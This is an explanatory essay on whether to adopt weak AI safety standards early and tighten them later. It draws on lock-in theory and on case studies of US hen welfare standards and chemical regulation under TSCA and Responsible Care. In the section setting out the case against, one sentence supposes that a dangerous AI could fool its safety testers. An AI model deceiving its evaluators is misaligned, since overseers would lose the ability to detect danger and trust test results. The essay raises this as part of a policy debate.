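# Lock-in and the case for adopting weak AI standards early and tightening them later

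## The argument for starting weak, and what lock-in means

A safety standard is a set of requirements for companies or their products. Companies can adopt one voluntarily, or a government can write it into law. Since 2023 the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have published safety standards for themselves, and legislatures have begun to pass their own. Many of these standards are weak, meaning that they require little more than the leading companies already do or that nobody enforces them.

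People who want strict rules for AI disagree about what to do when someone offers them a weak standard. They can back it now and plan to tighten it later, hold out for a strong one and risk ending up with nothing, or wait until researchers understand the risks better. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) complained in Lawfare that writers who accept the need for targeted rules on catastrophic AI risks keep opposing the actual bills. The AI publication Transformer reported one proposal for using the wait to prepare, in which policymakers would draw up a blueprint that pairs particular model capabilities or demonstrated harms with particular responses.

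### Karnofsky's case for an early standard

Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation non-profit METR develop the idea of company safety policies, argued for starting early in several essays in 2023 and 2024. He disclosed a conflict of interest each time. He is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI company, and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He began working full-time at Anthropic in January 2025.

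Karnofsky's argument begins with getting companies to adopt practical commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must delay release or development until certain protections are in place. His example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company could offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. It would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

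The conditional form makes agreement easier because people can sign whether they expect such models soon or decades from now. Those who expect them soon can expect real protections soon, while those who don't will have to do little beyond running tests until the models arrive. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a policy of this kind, called a safety framework, on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

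Once a company has announced a standard, backing out becomes harder. Karnofsky (2026) argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that has publicly described what safe development requires will work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short, even if the commitment is not ironclad.

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, thought the best possible regulation would be very hard to design, and preferred that somebody make a rough attempt, find its faults and improve it. He cared more about getting companies to agree that some conditions would justify pausing AI development than about the exact conditions, which later versions could get right.

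In the September 2024 paper, Karnofsky sketched a timeline in which law comes last. Over the following one to two years, more companies, and perhaps governments, would publish commitments, while those that already had them learned what worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Perhaps as soon as two years on, policymakers could write regulations based on practices that had proved workable. He did not think voluntary commitments would be enough, since nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing towards a large commercial opportunity. He had already written in the 2023 essay that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies impose on themselves.

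Peter Wildeford cited aviation as a precedent for this sequence in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and US regulators later built formal rules on them.

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* that waiting for the science could take decades. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risks of a limited set of accidents, and drug regulators can demand trials with outcomes fixed in advance, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI systems that do not exist. He recommended "early release and iteration", in which companies treat safety policies the way software companies treat products. They would publish a rough policy, try it, notice the problems and publish a better one. On this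 view, critics should worry less about how rigorous the first version is than about how often the company revises it. He acknowledged that there had been few public revisions so far.

In the same essay, Karnofsky conceded that a legislature cannot revise a statute as often as a company can reissue its policy. Each amendment means another political fight, possibly with a different balance of power, and a new agency is hard to abolish or restrain once it has its powers. He therefore suggested laws with little fixed content. A statute could require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to them. Governments could create institutes that publish advice but cannot enforce it, and give them more power later if they earn credibility. Legislatures could also set out in broad terms which lawsuits people may bring over AI harms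 and let courts judge the cases.

These suggestions reduce the risk of locking a bad technical requirement into law. They do less to reduce the risk of locking in a lax one, because if every amendment requires a new political fight, tightening the rule will require one too.

Company policies also proved harder to revise than Karnofsky had hoped. He wrote in 2026 that he began pushing for a new version of Anthropic's framework in February 2025, and the company published it a year later. The new version dropped what many readers had taken to be a promise to pause unilaterally, and many of them regarded the loosening itself as dishonourable. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected that reaction. Advocates of starting weak usually hope for a ratchet, a provision or process that makes tightening a rule easier than loosening it. His remark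 suggests that a ratchet will lead companies to promise less at the start, because they expect to be unable to back out.

Karnofsky was also disappointed about the last step. Some of the most promising AI laws that passed or nearly passed required companies to have a safety framework, but none came close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. He concluded that, given the politics at the time, lawmakers would much more readily require practices AI developers had already adopted than ones none of them had.

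### The case against

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and doubts that weak rules offer much protection in the meantime. Dickens gives mandatory safety tests only a small chance of catching an extinction-level danger, because an AI capable enough to kill everyone would also be able to fool its testers. A rule that forced developers to shut down a dangerous model would help more, but it would no longer be weak.

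The second complaint is that campaigners who spend their time on a weak law are not spending it on a strong one, and they may not have much time. Dickens limits this complaint to organisations that make weak rules their main work. Publicly supporting SB 53 in California or the RAISE Act in New York, two bills on frontier AI, took nothing away from stronger bills, because no stronger bill was competing with them.

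Dickens also raises regulation fatigue, in which legislators resist new rules because they think the existing ones are enough. Dickens could not determine whether this happens more often than the opposite, where a small rule makes a bigger one easier to accept. There are examples of both, and psychological research on whether a small request prepares people for a larger one gave mixed results. The essay favours weak rules but favours strong ones more, so its argument is about where to put effort and is not a reason to vote against a weak bill.

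Karnofsky anticipated the fatigue problem in the 2023 essay. He worried that governments might treat company policies as sufficient and either decline to regulate or simply copy the policies into law, but he judged the risk low. He reasoned that politicians will treat the companies' own standard as a minimum if the public wants rules well beyond what companies support, and that otherwise a company standard that includes conditional pauses is better than nothing.

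That answer assumes that political support is fixed. The objection is that a weak standard changes that support by lowering demand for a stronger one, an effect called forestalling. Forestalling would move a country from the first of his two situations into the second. One of the main questions dividing the two camps is therefore how common and how large this effect is, and reasoning alone will not settle it.

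A sharper version of the objection concerns weak laws that forbid stronger ones. In June 2025, the US Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) responded with *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, written at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They warned that Congress might instead pass a federal law that required some basic disclosures from AI companies and barred the states from requiring more. They supported disclosure rules but thought this combination would be as harmful as having no regulation.

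Their precedent is facial recognition. Around 2019, when campaigners were calling for bans on police use, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began supporting mild versions of it. Washington State then passed a law, with Microsoft's backing, that relied on optional audits and consultation, according to Brennan and colleagues. In this case, a company helped pass a weaker law than campaigners wanted. But the forestalling argument depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the case does not show that Washington would have passed a ban.

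Wildeford broadly favours voluntary commitments as a beginning but doubts there will be enough time to tighten them. Aviation had decades to turn practice into law, and there may be less time with AI. Failures can also lead to better rules, but only if people survive to write them. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. A global AI disaster might leave nobody alive to make such a correction.

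### Path dependence and lock-in

Both camps believe that the first rule affects later ones. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices change how expensive or likely later ones are. Lock-in is strong path dependence, in which a rule stays in place because changing it has become too expensive or politically too hard.

In the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) worked out the basic mechanism of lock-in for technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first adopter takes A because 10 is more than 8. The second compares 11 with 8 and also takes A. Everyone afterwards does the same, because A keeps gaining value while B, with no users, stays at 8. The eleventh adopter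 receives 20 from A, but would have received 28 from B if the first ten had chosen it.

Each person in this example took the better option available, but the cost of changing course still rises. A subsidy slightly above 2 would have persuaded the first adopter to choose B, while the eleventh would need more than 12.

Arthur's main model adds chance. Two groups of adopters, one inclined to technology A and the other to technology B, arrive in random order, and each adoption makes the chosen technology more attractive to both groups. The lead goes back and forth until one technology is so far ahead that even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, and from then on everyone does. An observer who knew everything about the two technologies except the order of arrival could not have predicted the winner.

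*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies the idea to political science and illustrates it with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three, and after a second red it is three in four. The early draws decide most of the result, because by the time the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw shifts the proportions by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

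Pierson thought politics was especially prone to such processes because formal institutions resist change, people with authority can use it to gain more, and it is often hard to tell whether a policy is working. To keep the model simple, Arthur had also assumed that nobody owned the technologies or could manipulate the choice between them. Neither assumption holds for a safety standard, because the companies that must follow it can lobby over its content.

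Pierson reserved the term path dependence for processes in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. The broader definition is more useful for safety standards because it allows early events to push later ones in either direction. Pierson noted that, under this definition, an early event can matter because it provokes a reaction against it. If a weak law angered the public into demanding a better one, that would be path dependence without lock-in, and it is one outcome that advocates of starting weak can hope for.

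In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) doubted that markets often lock in to errors that people know about and could fix. They argued that two of the three things economists call path dependence are common but don't support the idea that markets often do this. The same doubt applies to regulation, since a weak rule that survives for thirty years may be locked in, or most voters and legislators may still prefer it.

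### How an early rule can harden, and how it can help

An early weak rule can become harder to replace in several ways:

- Through anchoring, revisions stay near the level of strictness and participation that the first version set, a tendency Karnofsky himself noticed in farm animal welfare standards.
- Through forestalling, the public and its representatives come to think they have dealt with the problem and stop asking for more.
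- Grandfathering exempts products or plants that existed before the rule, which gives their owners a reason to defend the exemption.
- Preemption, the legal overriding of state or local law by a higher government's law, blocks stricter rules when the higher law is a ceiling, which forbids other authorities to demand more, but not when it is a floor, which lets them.
- An industry that grows rich under a lax rule has more money and more allies with which to fight a strict one.

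An early rule can also prepare the way for a stronger one:

- Required tests and reports produce measurements, which legislators can use later to decide where a binding limit should go.
- A new standards body or safety institute hires experts and gives a future law somebody to carry it out.
- Companies that already meet a standard can become its supporters, since a law would put the same costs on their competitors.
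- A practice that several companies follow gives lawmakers a precedent, and, as Wildeford pointed out, courts can use it to judge whether another company was negligent.

One law can do several of these things at once. The federal disclosure law that Brennan and colleagues feared, for example, would have given regulators better measurements and also prevented states from setting stricter rules. An advocate deciding whether to support a weak bill therefore has to assess its provisions separately, and the preemption clause before most of the others.

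## Welfare standards for egg-laying hens in the United States

Karnofsky's worry about first drafts came from what he learned about farming in a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who ran the farm animal welfare programme at the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he described two broad kinds of animal welfare standards. Some require only what is already common in the industry, and nearly every producer joins. Others, run by independent non-profits, require more and attract fewer producers. People revising a standard probably try to keep participation roughly the same, so the strictness of the first version anchors later ones. Karnofsky concluded that the first version could be crucially important, but he also noted that anyone who dislikes an existing standard can found a competing one.

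### The producers' own standard

United Egg Producers (UEP), a cooperative of American egg farmers, published its first welfare guidelines in the early 1980s. In 1999, as public concern about hens grew, it asked Jeffrey Armstrong of Michigan State University to choose a committee of unpaid experts to review the science. The committee reported in 2000, and UEP launched a certification programme based on its advice in April 2002. UEP's *Animal Husbandry Guidelines for U.S. Egg Laying Flocks* (2010) says one aim of the project was to produce guidelines "driven by the industry rather than government mandates or legislation", so the project was partly meant to forestall government regulation.

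About 95% of American eggs came from caged hens, so the committee started with cages. It found that hens laid fewer eggs and died more often when each had less than 67 to 86 square inches of space. UEP set its minimum for white hens at the bottom of that range, 67 square inches (a sheet of American letter paper is 93.5), and gave farmers six years to reach it. Chicks hatched after April 2002 had to have 56 square inches each as adults, and the figure rose in four steps to 67 for those hatched after April 2008. The minimum for brown hens, which are larger, rose from 63 to 76.

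The programme also had a grandfathering clause, which let farmers with older cages meet the space requirement as an average across a hen house. Cages bought after 2003 had to provide the full space for every hen. The programme was otherwise fairly strict. A certified company had to follow the guidelines for all its flocks, including those whose eggs it sold without the seal. It also had to pass a yearly audit, which it failed if it gave hens too little space, whatever it scored on the rest.

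By 2010, certified farms produced more than 80% of American eggs. The share later passed 90%, according to United Egg Producers' *The Unscrambled Egg* (2024).

The cage rules fit Bollard's account reasonably well. All the increases in space came from the timetable that UEP published at the start, and the 2010 edition added no further steps. UEP did tighten another rule. Farmers used to withhold feed for 4 to 14 days to make hens moult and begin a new laying cycle. UEP paid five universities to look for alternatives and banned the practice from January 2006, after research and farm trials had produced a workable substitute. A standard-setter that wants to keep its members would probably tighten a rule when compliance becomes affordable.

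But the 2002 programme revised UEP's guidelines from the 1980s, and UEP described the committee's recommendations as major and costly changes. Outside pressure had moved the industry away from its original guidelines at least once. Some of that pressure came from customers. In August 2000, McDonald's told its egg suppliers to give each hen 72 square inches, more than UEP would require of most farms eight years later.

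### The "Animal Care Certified" seal

Certified farms at first sold their eggs under a seal that read "Animal Care Certified". In June 2003 the campaign group Compassion Over Killing complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. The advertising industry's self-regulatory body also examined the seal and decided that shoppers could reasonably take the words to promise more humane treatment than the guidelines required. An appeal board agreed. When UEP did too little to comply, the reviewers referred the case to the FTC in July 2004.

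UEP then changed the wording to "United Egg Producers Certified" and agreed to clear the old cartons from shops by the end of March 2006. FTC staff accepted this as sufficient in a letter to UEP and closed the matter without a formal ruling (FTC 2005). A UEP spokesman denied that the old seal was misleading but said the dispute was hurting business, according to Packaging World's *Egg producers change seal*.

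The hens lived under the same rules before and after the change. The case shows how a weak standard could prevent a better one, since shoppers who believe that the hens are well treated have less reason to pay for cage-free eggs or vote for a law. However, the reviewers' finding was about what shoppers could reasonably infer, and it does not show that the seal reduced demand for reform.

Grocery chains sued UEP and several producers, alleging that the extra cage space was a pretext for keeping fewer hens and raising the price of eggs. A Pennsylvania jury rejected the claim (Law360, *Pa. Jury Fries Egg Price Fixing Conspiracy Claims*, 2019), and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2021. In a separate case brought by Kraft and other food manufacturers, an Illinois jury found in 2023 that producers had conspired to raise prices and awarded $17.7 million, which the judge said would be trebled.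 If the Illinois jury was right, restricting supply was profitable for the industry, and farmers may have had reasons to join the programme that had little to do with hen welfare.

### The ways around it

Two rival standards emerged but stayed small next to UEP's programme. The non-profit Humane Farm Animal Care launched Certified Humane, which forbids cages, in 2003. Animal Welfare Approved, which requires access to pasture, followed in 2006. In 2010 UEP estimated that about 5% of American eggs came from cage-free farms of any kind. The competing labels gave concerned shoppers a better option but left the great majority of hens in cages.

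Campaigners had more success with voters. In 2008 Californians passed Proposition 2, which from 2015 required that hens have room to lie down, stand up, turn around and extend their limbs. It set no minimum in square inches and left unclear whether large cages would comply. Two years later the legislature passed AB 1437, which extended the requirement to eggs from other states so that California's farmers would not lose sales to competitors with lower costs. Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, set a minimum of 144 square inches per hen from 2020 and banned the sale of eggs from caged hens from 2022. California thus began with a vague law and tightened it twice in ten years, much as advocates of starting weak would hope.

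Between those two votes, reformers nearly accepted a national compromise. In July 2011 UEP and the Humane Society of the United States, which had led the campaign for Proposition 2, agreed to jointly ask Congress for a federal law. As part of the deal, the Humane Society dropped planned ballot measures in Washington and Oregon. The resulting bill would have phased out ordinary cages over about fifteen years in favor of larger ones with perches, nests and at least 124 square inches for each white hen. It would also have required egg cartons to state how the hens lived. Animal groups had sought a similar labelling rule in a petition to the FTC in December 2010.

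The bill would also have barred states from setting different requirements for hen housing. Pork and beef producers fought it because they feared Congress would regulate their animals next. Congress left the bill out of the 2014 farm bill, and the two partners let their agreement lapse.

If the bill had passed, its preemption clause would have blocked Proposition 12's cage-free requirements and the cage-free laws that Washington and Oregon passed in 2019. But hens in states without such laws would have had nearly twice the space that UEP required. There are many such hens, so it is hard to say whether the bill's failure left American hens better or worse off overall.

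The next push came through the companies that buy eggs. In September 2015 McDonald's promised to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and Walmart and most other large grocers and restaurant chains made similar pledges over the following year or so. Bollard thought pressure from activists, including protesters who took no part in writing standards, had been important in winning these pledges. The pledges had no legal force, and the results were uneven. McDonald's finished its American conversion about two years early. Ohlemeier (2026) reported in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods were still falling short of promises they had made a decade before.

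Farmers nevertheless rebuilt their hen houses on a large scale. United Egg Producers' *Cage Free Quagmire* (2023) reports that the cage-free share of hens on certified farms rose from 19% in 2019 to 32% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. These farms produce the great majority of American eggs, so the figures are a fair guide to the national flock. The figures do not separate the effect of the pledges from that of the state laws, because farmers were preparing for both at once. In 2023, 21 years after the programme began, more than half of the hens on certified farms were still in cages.

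### An industry figure in state law

UEP remained influential after voters turned against cages. In 2006 it had also asked its scientific committee for cage-free guidelines, and by 2010 these required one square foot (144 square inches) of floor per hen in houses with several tiers of platforms. Proposition 12's cage-free space requirement comes from the 2017 edition of the same guidelines. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Animal Care Program Guidance* still lists one square foot per hen for multi-tier houses.

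Massachusetts replaced a stricter minimum with the industry's figure. Voters had approved a minimum of 1.5 square feet in 2016. In December 2021, shortly before the rule took effect, the legislature cut it to one square foot for multi-tier houses, with the support of the Humane Society and other groups that had campaigned for the original measure. Supporters argued that hens in these houses can use the vertical space, and that a requirement different from other states' would make eggs scarce. The second argument resembles Arthur's model of lock-in, since each state that adopted the common figure made it more expensive for another to choose a different one.

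United Egg Producers' (UEP) *Cage-Free Housing Animal Welfare Guidelines for U.S. Egg Laying Flocks* (2023) also kept floor space at the 2017 level, though it changed other rules. Reformers got hens out of cages in several states, but those hens get the amount of floor space that UEP chose. Anchoring was therefore stronger in the cage-free rules than in the industry as a whole.

### Challenges in court

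Opponents of the state laws have challenged them in court. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by pork producers to Proposition 12, which also covers pigs. In July 2025 the Trump administration's Justice Department sued California, arguing that the federal Egg Products Inspection Act, which governs the safety and labelling of eggs, preempts the state's hen welfare laws.

Judge Mark Scarsi dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the department had not shown that the laws injured the federal government, as standing requires. Scarsi warned that without this requirement the government could start "a campaign of preemption suits" against state laws it disliked, as Agri-Pulse's *Judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit challenging California layer welfare laws* reported. A federal judge in California later refused to throw out the government's challenge but allowed the state to appeal immediately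 on standing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*.

A similar suit against Michigan failed in October 2026. Judge Jane Beckering also found that the government lacked standing and did not decide whether the state law conflicts with the federal act (Arney, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*). The preemption argument therefore remains open.

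In November 2026, however, a state judge struck down Arizona's rule after rejecting the agriculture department's claim to broad authority over the matter (Fischer, 2026, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*). The rule was open to this objection because it was an agency regulation rather than a law passed by voters or a legislature.

Some egg farmers now support the state laws. The Association of California Egg Farmers joined the federal case as a defendant and asked the court to rule against the government, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*. Its members have already paid to convert their farms, and without the sales ban they would have to compete with cheaper eggs from caged hens. Michigan's farmers are in a similar position. The state's poultry association says all eggs produced there are already cage-free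 (Heslip, 2026, *Trump administration’s challenge to Michigan cage-free law dismissed*).

### Did the weak standard slow reform?

Reformers mostly bypassed the United Egg Producers (UEP) standard when they sought changes to cages. The standard was meant to keep hen welfare out of legislation, but Californians passed a hen welfare law six years after the programme began.

UEP's programme may still have delayed stronger standards somewhat. The trade associations of grocers and chain restaurants endorsed its guidelines, which gave retailers less need to write their own, as McDonald's had done. The European Union, by contrast, passed a law in 1999 that banned ordinary cages from 2012. But European politics differed from American politics well before UEP certified anyone, so the comparison is weak evidence that the programme caused the delay. The programme also helped a little. Caged hens got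 about 20% more space between 2002 and 2008, and legislators who later wanted to ban cages had a definition of cage-free housing that farmers already accepted.

Bypassing the standard depended on conditions that may not exist in other industries. Campaigners could embarrass well-known brands that bought eggs, and California's constitution let them put a law to voters. They also had time, because a ten-year delay, though terrible for the hens alive during it, did not prevent later reform. UEP's programme was voluntary, so it could not stop states from requiring more. The joint federal bill would have stopped them, although it would have required far more space per hen than UEP's programme ever did.

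## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the 1976 US chemicals law

American egg farmers had a weak voluntary standard but no federal law on how to house hens. Chemical manufacturers had a weak federal law, passed in 1976, and adopted a weak voluntary standard in the late 1980s. The core of the law stayed the same for forty years. The voluntary standard changed sooner, after researchers found that companies following it were not cleaning up any faster than the rest of the industry.

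### What the law exempted

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over most industrial chemicals, but not those in products such as pesticides, food and drugs, which had their own laws. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days in advance so the agency could review it. Chemicals already in use could stay on the market without any safety testing, and EPA could restrict one only after finding that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the law did not define.

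This exemption covered most of the market. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Over the next 25 years, EPA required companies to test fewer than 200 of them. The agency needed a good deal of evidence about a chemical before it could order a test. It had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It also had to find that the existing data were inadequate and that only testing would fill the gap.

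The rules for new chemicals were also lax. Companies did not have to test a chemical before notifying EPA, and most did not, so the agency estimated toxicity from models and from data on similar molecules. About 95% of the notices contained information claimed as confidential, which EPA generally could not share with state regulators. TSCA produced few measurements, and EPA could not share many of those it had, although advocates of starting weak hope that an early law will at least produce measurements for a later one.

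Grandfathering also made the old chemicals harder to remove over time. A company with a safer substitute had to submit it for review, while the chemical it would replace needed no review. Manufacturers built more of their products around the older chemicals, which raised the cost of banning them. TSCA required EPA to weigh that cost and consider whether substitutes existed, so the industry's growing dependence on a chemical became a legal argument against regulating it. This resembles Arthur's model of lock-in, except that the law itself added to the older chemicals' advantage.

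### The asbestos ruling

The EPA chose asbestos as the test case for its power to ban existing chemicals because few people doubted that it caused cancer. The agency announced its plans in 1979 and in 1989 issued a rule that would have banned almost all uses in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and would cost roughly $450 million to $800 million.

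Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the rule. TSCA required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measures that would protect people adequately, from a list that ran from warning labels to a complete ban. The court held that EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of each, and could choose a ban only if no milder option was adequate. EPA had instead compared no further regulation under TSCA with an end to the manufacture of asbestos products.

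The judges also objected that EPA had counted only the lives saved over the first thirteen years and treated any later ones as an unquantified extra benefit. By that count, banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. EPA had also declined to assess the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, defended the court's decision as an example of how courts can prevent wasteful regulation.

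The court sent the matter back to EPA and did not rule out another attempt. Officials at first told Congress that the ban was still possible. But the agency never reissued the ban, and in 1994 it told GAO that it would most likely not attempt further comprehensive bans under this part of the law.

Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used EPA's internal records to dispute the usual explanation that the statute required more proof than any agency could supply. The White House budget office caused much of the ten-year delay after asbestos companies lobbied it. EPA officials then left risks to the general population and some known diseases out of their analysis, and refused to put a monetary value on the lives they did count. Rothschild calculates that the benefits would have exceeded the costs if EPA had used the standard methods of the time.

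If Rothschild is right, TSCA made a ban difficult but not impossible, and EPA contributed to the lock-in by concluding that it could not win. Reformers would also have spent two decades trying to fix a part of the law that had not caused the failure.

### State laws and the bargain of 2016

Congress held hearings on TSCA's failures in 1994, but reform bills kept stalling. Senators Frank Lautenberg and James Jeffords introduced one in 2005, at about the time GAO published its criticisms of the law, as Bergeson (2005) reported in *GAO Recommends TSCA Improvements, and a Senate Bill Responds with a Proposal*. A 2010 bill would have required companies to show that their chemicals were safe, and another bill followed in 2013. According to Rothschild, reformers could not get Republican support until the states gave the industry a reason to want a new law.

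TSCA's original preemption clause blocked most state rules on a chemical once EPA had regulated it, but a state could still ban the chemical outright or apply for a waiver. EPA regulated so few existing chemicals that it seldom triggered the clause. By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, including bans on certain flame retardants and plastic additives. Manufacturers cannot easily make a different product for each state, so many reformulated their goods everywhere to meet the strictest rule. After Maine restricted BPA, the toymaker Hasbro removed the chemical from all its products.

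The chemical industry responded by asking Congress for a single national rule that would override the states, much as egg producers had done after Californians voted against cages. This gave Democrats a concession they could trade. Congress amended TSCA in 2016 with votes from both parties and named the new law after Lautenberg.

EPA must now ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction, although it still weighs costs when comparing its options. In return, the industry got broader preemption. When EPA finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states can no longer restrict that use.

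Disagreement over preempting state laws nearly prevented the deal. Under an early draft, states could not have acted on a high-priority chemical once EPA began studying it, and Senator Barbara Boxer of California called the proposal worse than the existing law. The final version gave states up to a year and a half to act after EPA announced which chemicals it would study. It also preserved state restrictions that were in place before 22 April 2016.

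The new law was partly anchored to the old one. Several members of Congress and environmental groups had wanted to replace "unreasonable risk" with "reasonable certainty of no harm", but the new law kept the 1976 phrase without defining it. It also didn't put the burden of proof on companies, as European law does. Rothschild thinks Democrats made a bad trade, because an administration that wants to avoid regulating can do so by assessing risks narrowly. During the first Trump administration, EPA ignored exposures that other laws covered and left out some health harms. If a narrow assessment led EPA to find no unreasonable risk, that finding could also prevent states from acting.

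The reform did lead to a new asbestos rule. In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos companies still imported. The new rule was also challenged in the Fifth Circuit, by parties including the industry's main trade association and a group representing asbestos victims, according to a brief published by the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2025).

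Congress has since come close to reopening the 2016 law. EPA's authority to charge companies fees under TSCA has an expiry date, and early in 2026 both chambers held hearings on draft bills that would have renewed the fees and amended the law. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that, with elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fees until 11 December 2026. People who want to tighten a weak law sometimes ask for an expiry date to force a second look, but their opponents can use that second look to try to loosen the law.

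### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public already distrusted chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could suffer for a careless one's conduct. Jennifer Nash, who studied industry codes like Responsible Care, observed that trade associations have policed their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

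The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member company had to join. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport and customers' handling of products. They specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper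 in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked these reports. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of the board responsible for enforcement described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One obstacle to enforcement was antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can go in punishing each other for breaking a collective agreement. Another was that the board consisted of executives from the member companies.

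The nuclear industry's self-regulation had stronger government backing than the chemical industry's. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American reactors on behalf of their owners, twice shared its findings with the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Chemical companies faced no comparable threat under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA).

### Pollution and accidents at members' plants

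King and Lenox could check the programme's results because federal law had required factories to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. They collected reports up to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but these were large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than this estimate counted as dirty for its type. By this measure, the companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members to begin with and improved more slowly afterwards.

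King and Lenox then compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had changed status, so the test was weak. They were therefore confident that Responsible Care had not sped up its members' progress, but less sure that it had slowed that progress.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members accounted for most of the acceleration. Their annual rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher after 1989 than before, compared with about 2 points higher for members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have turned public attention towards companies outside it. An industry that reported only its total emissions could have presented the same decade as a success for self-regulation.

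These comparisons have a selection problem because companies chose whether to join, and those that found pollution hardest to cut may have wanted membership most. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow without directly affecting emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

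The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of normal progress. The estimate depends on a company's plants not affecting one another's pollution. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty work to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the result to Responsible Care. If Dow instead transferred cleaner technology from one plant to the other, the method would make the programme look better than it was.

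An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and generally found no average effect on pollution per employee, though several of its tests showed increases of 7 to 9% in air pollution. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce its members' pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it by any particular amount.

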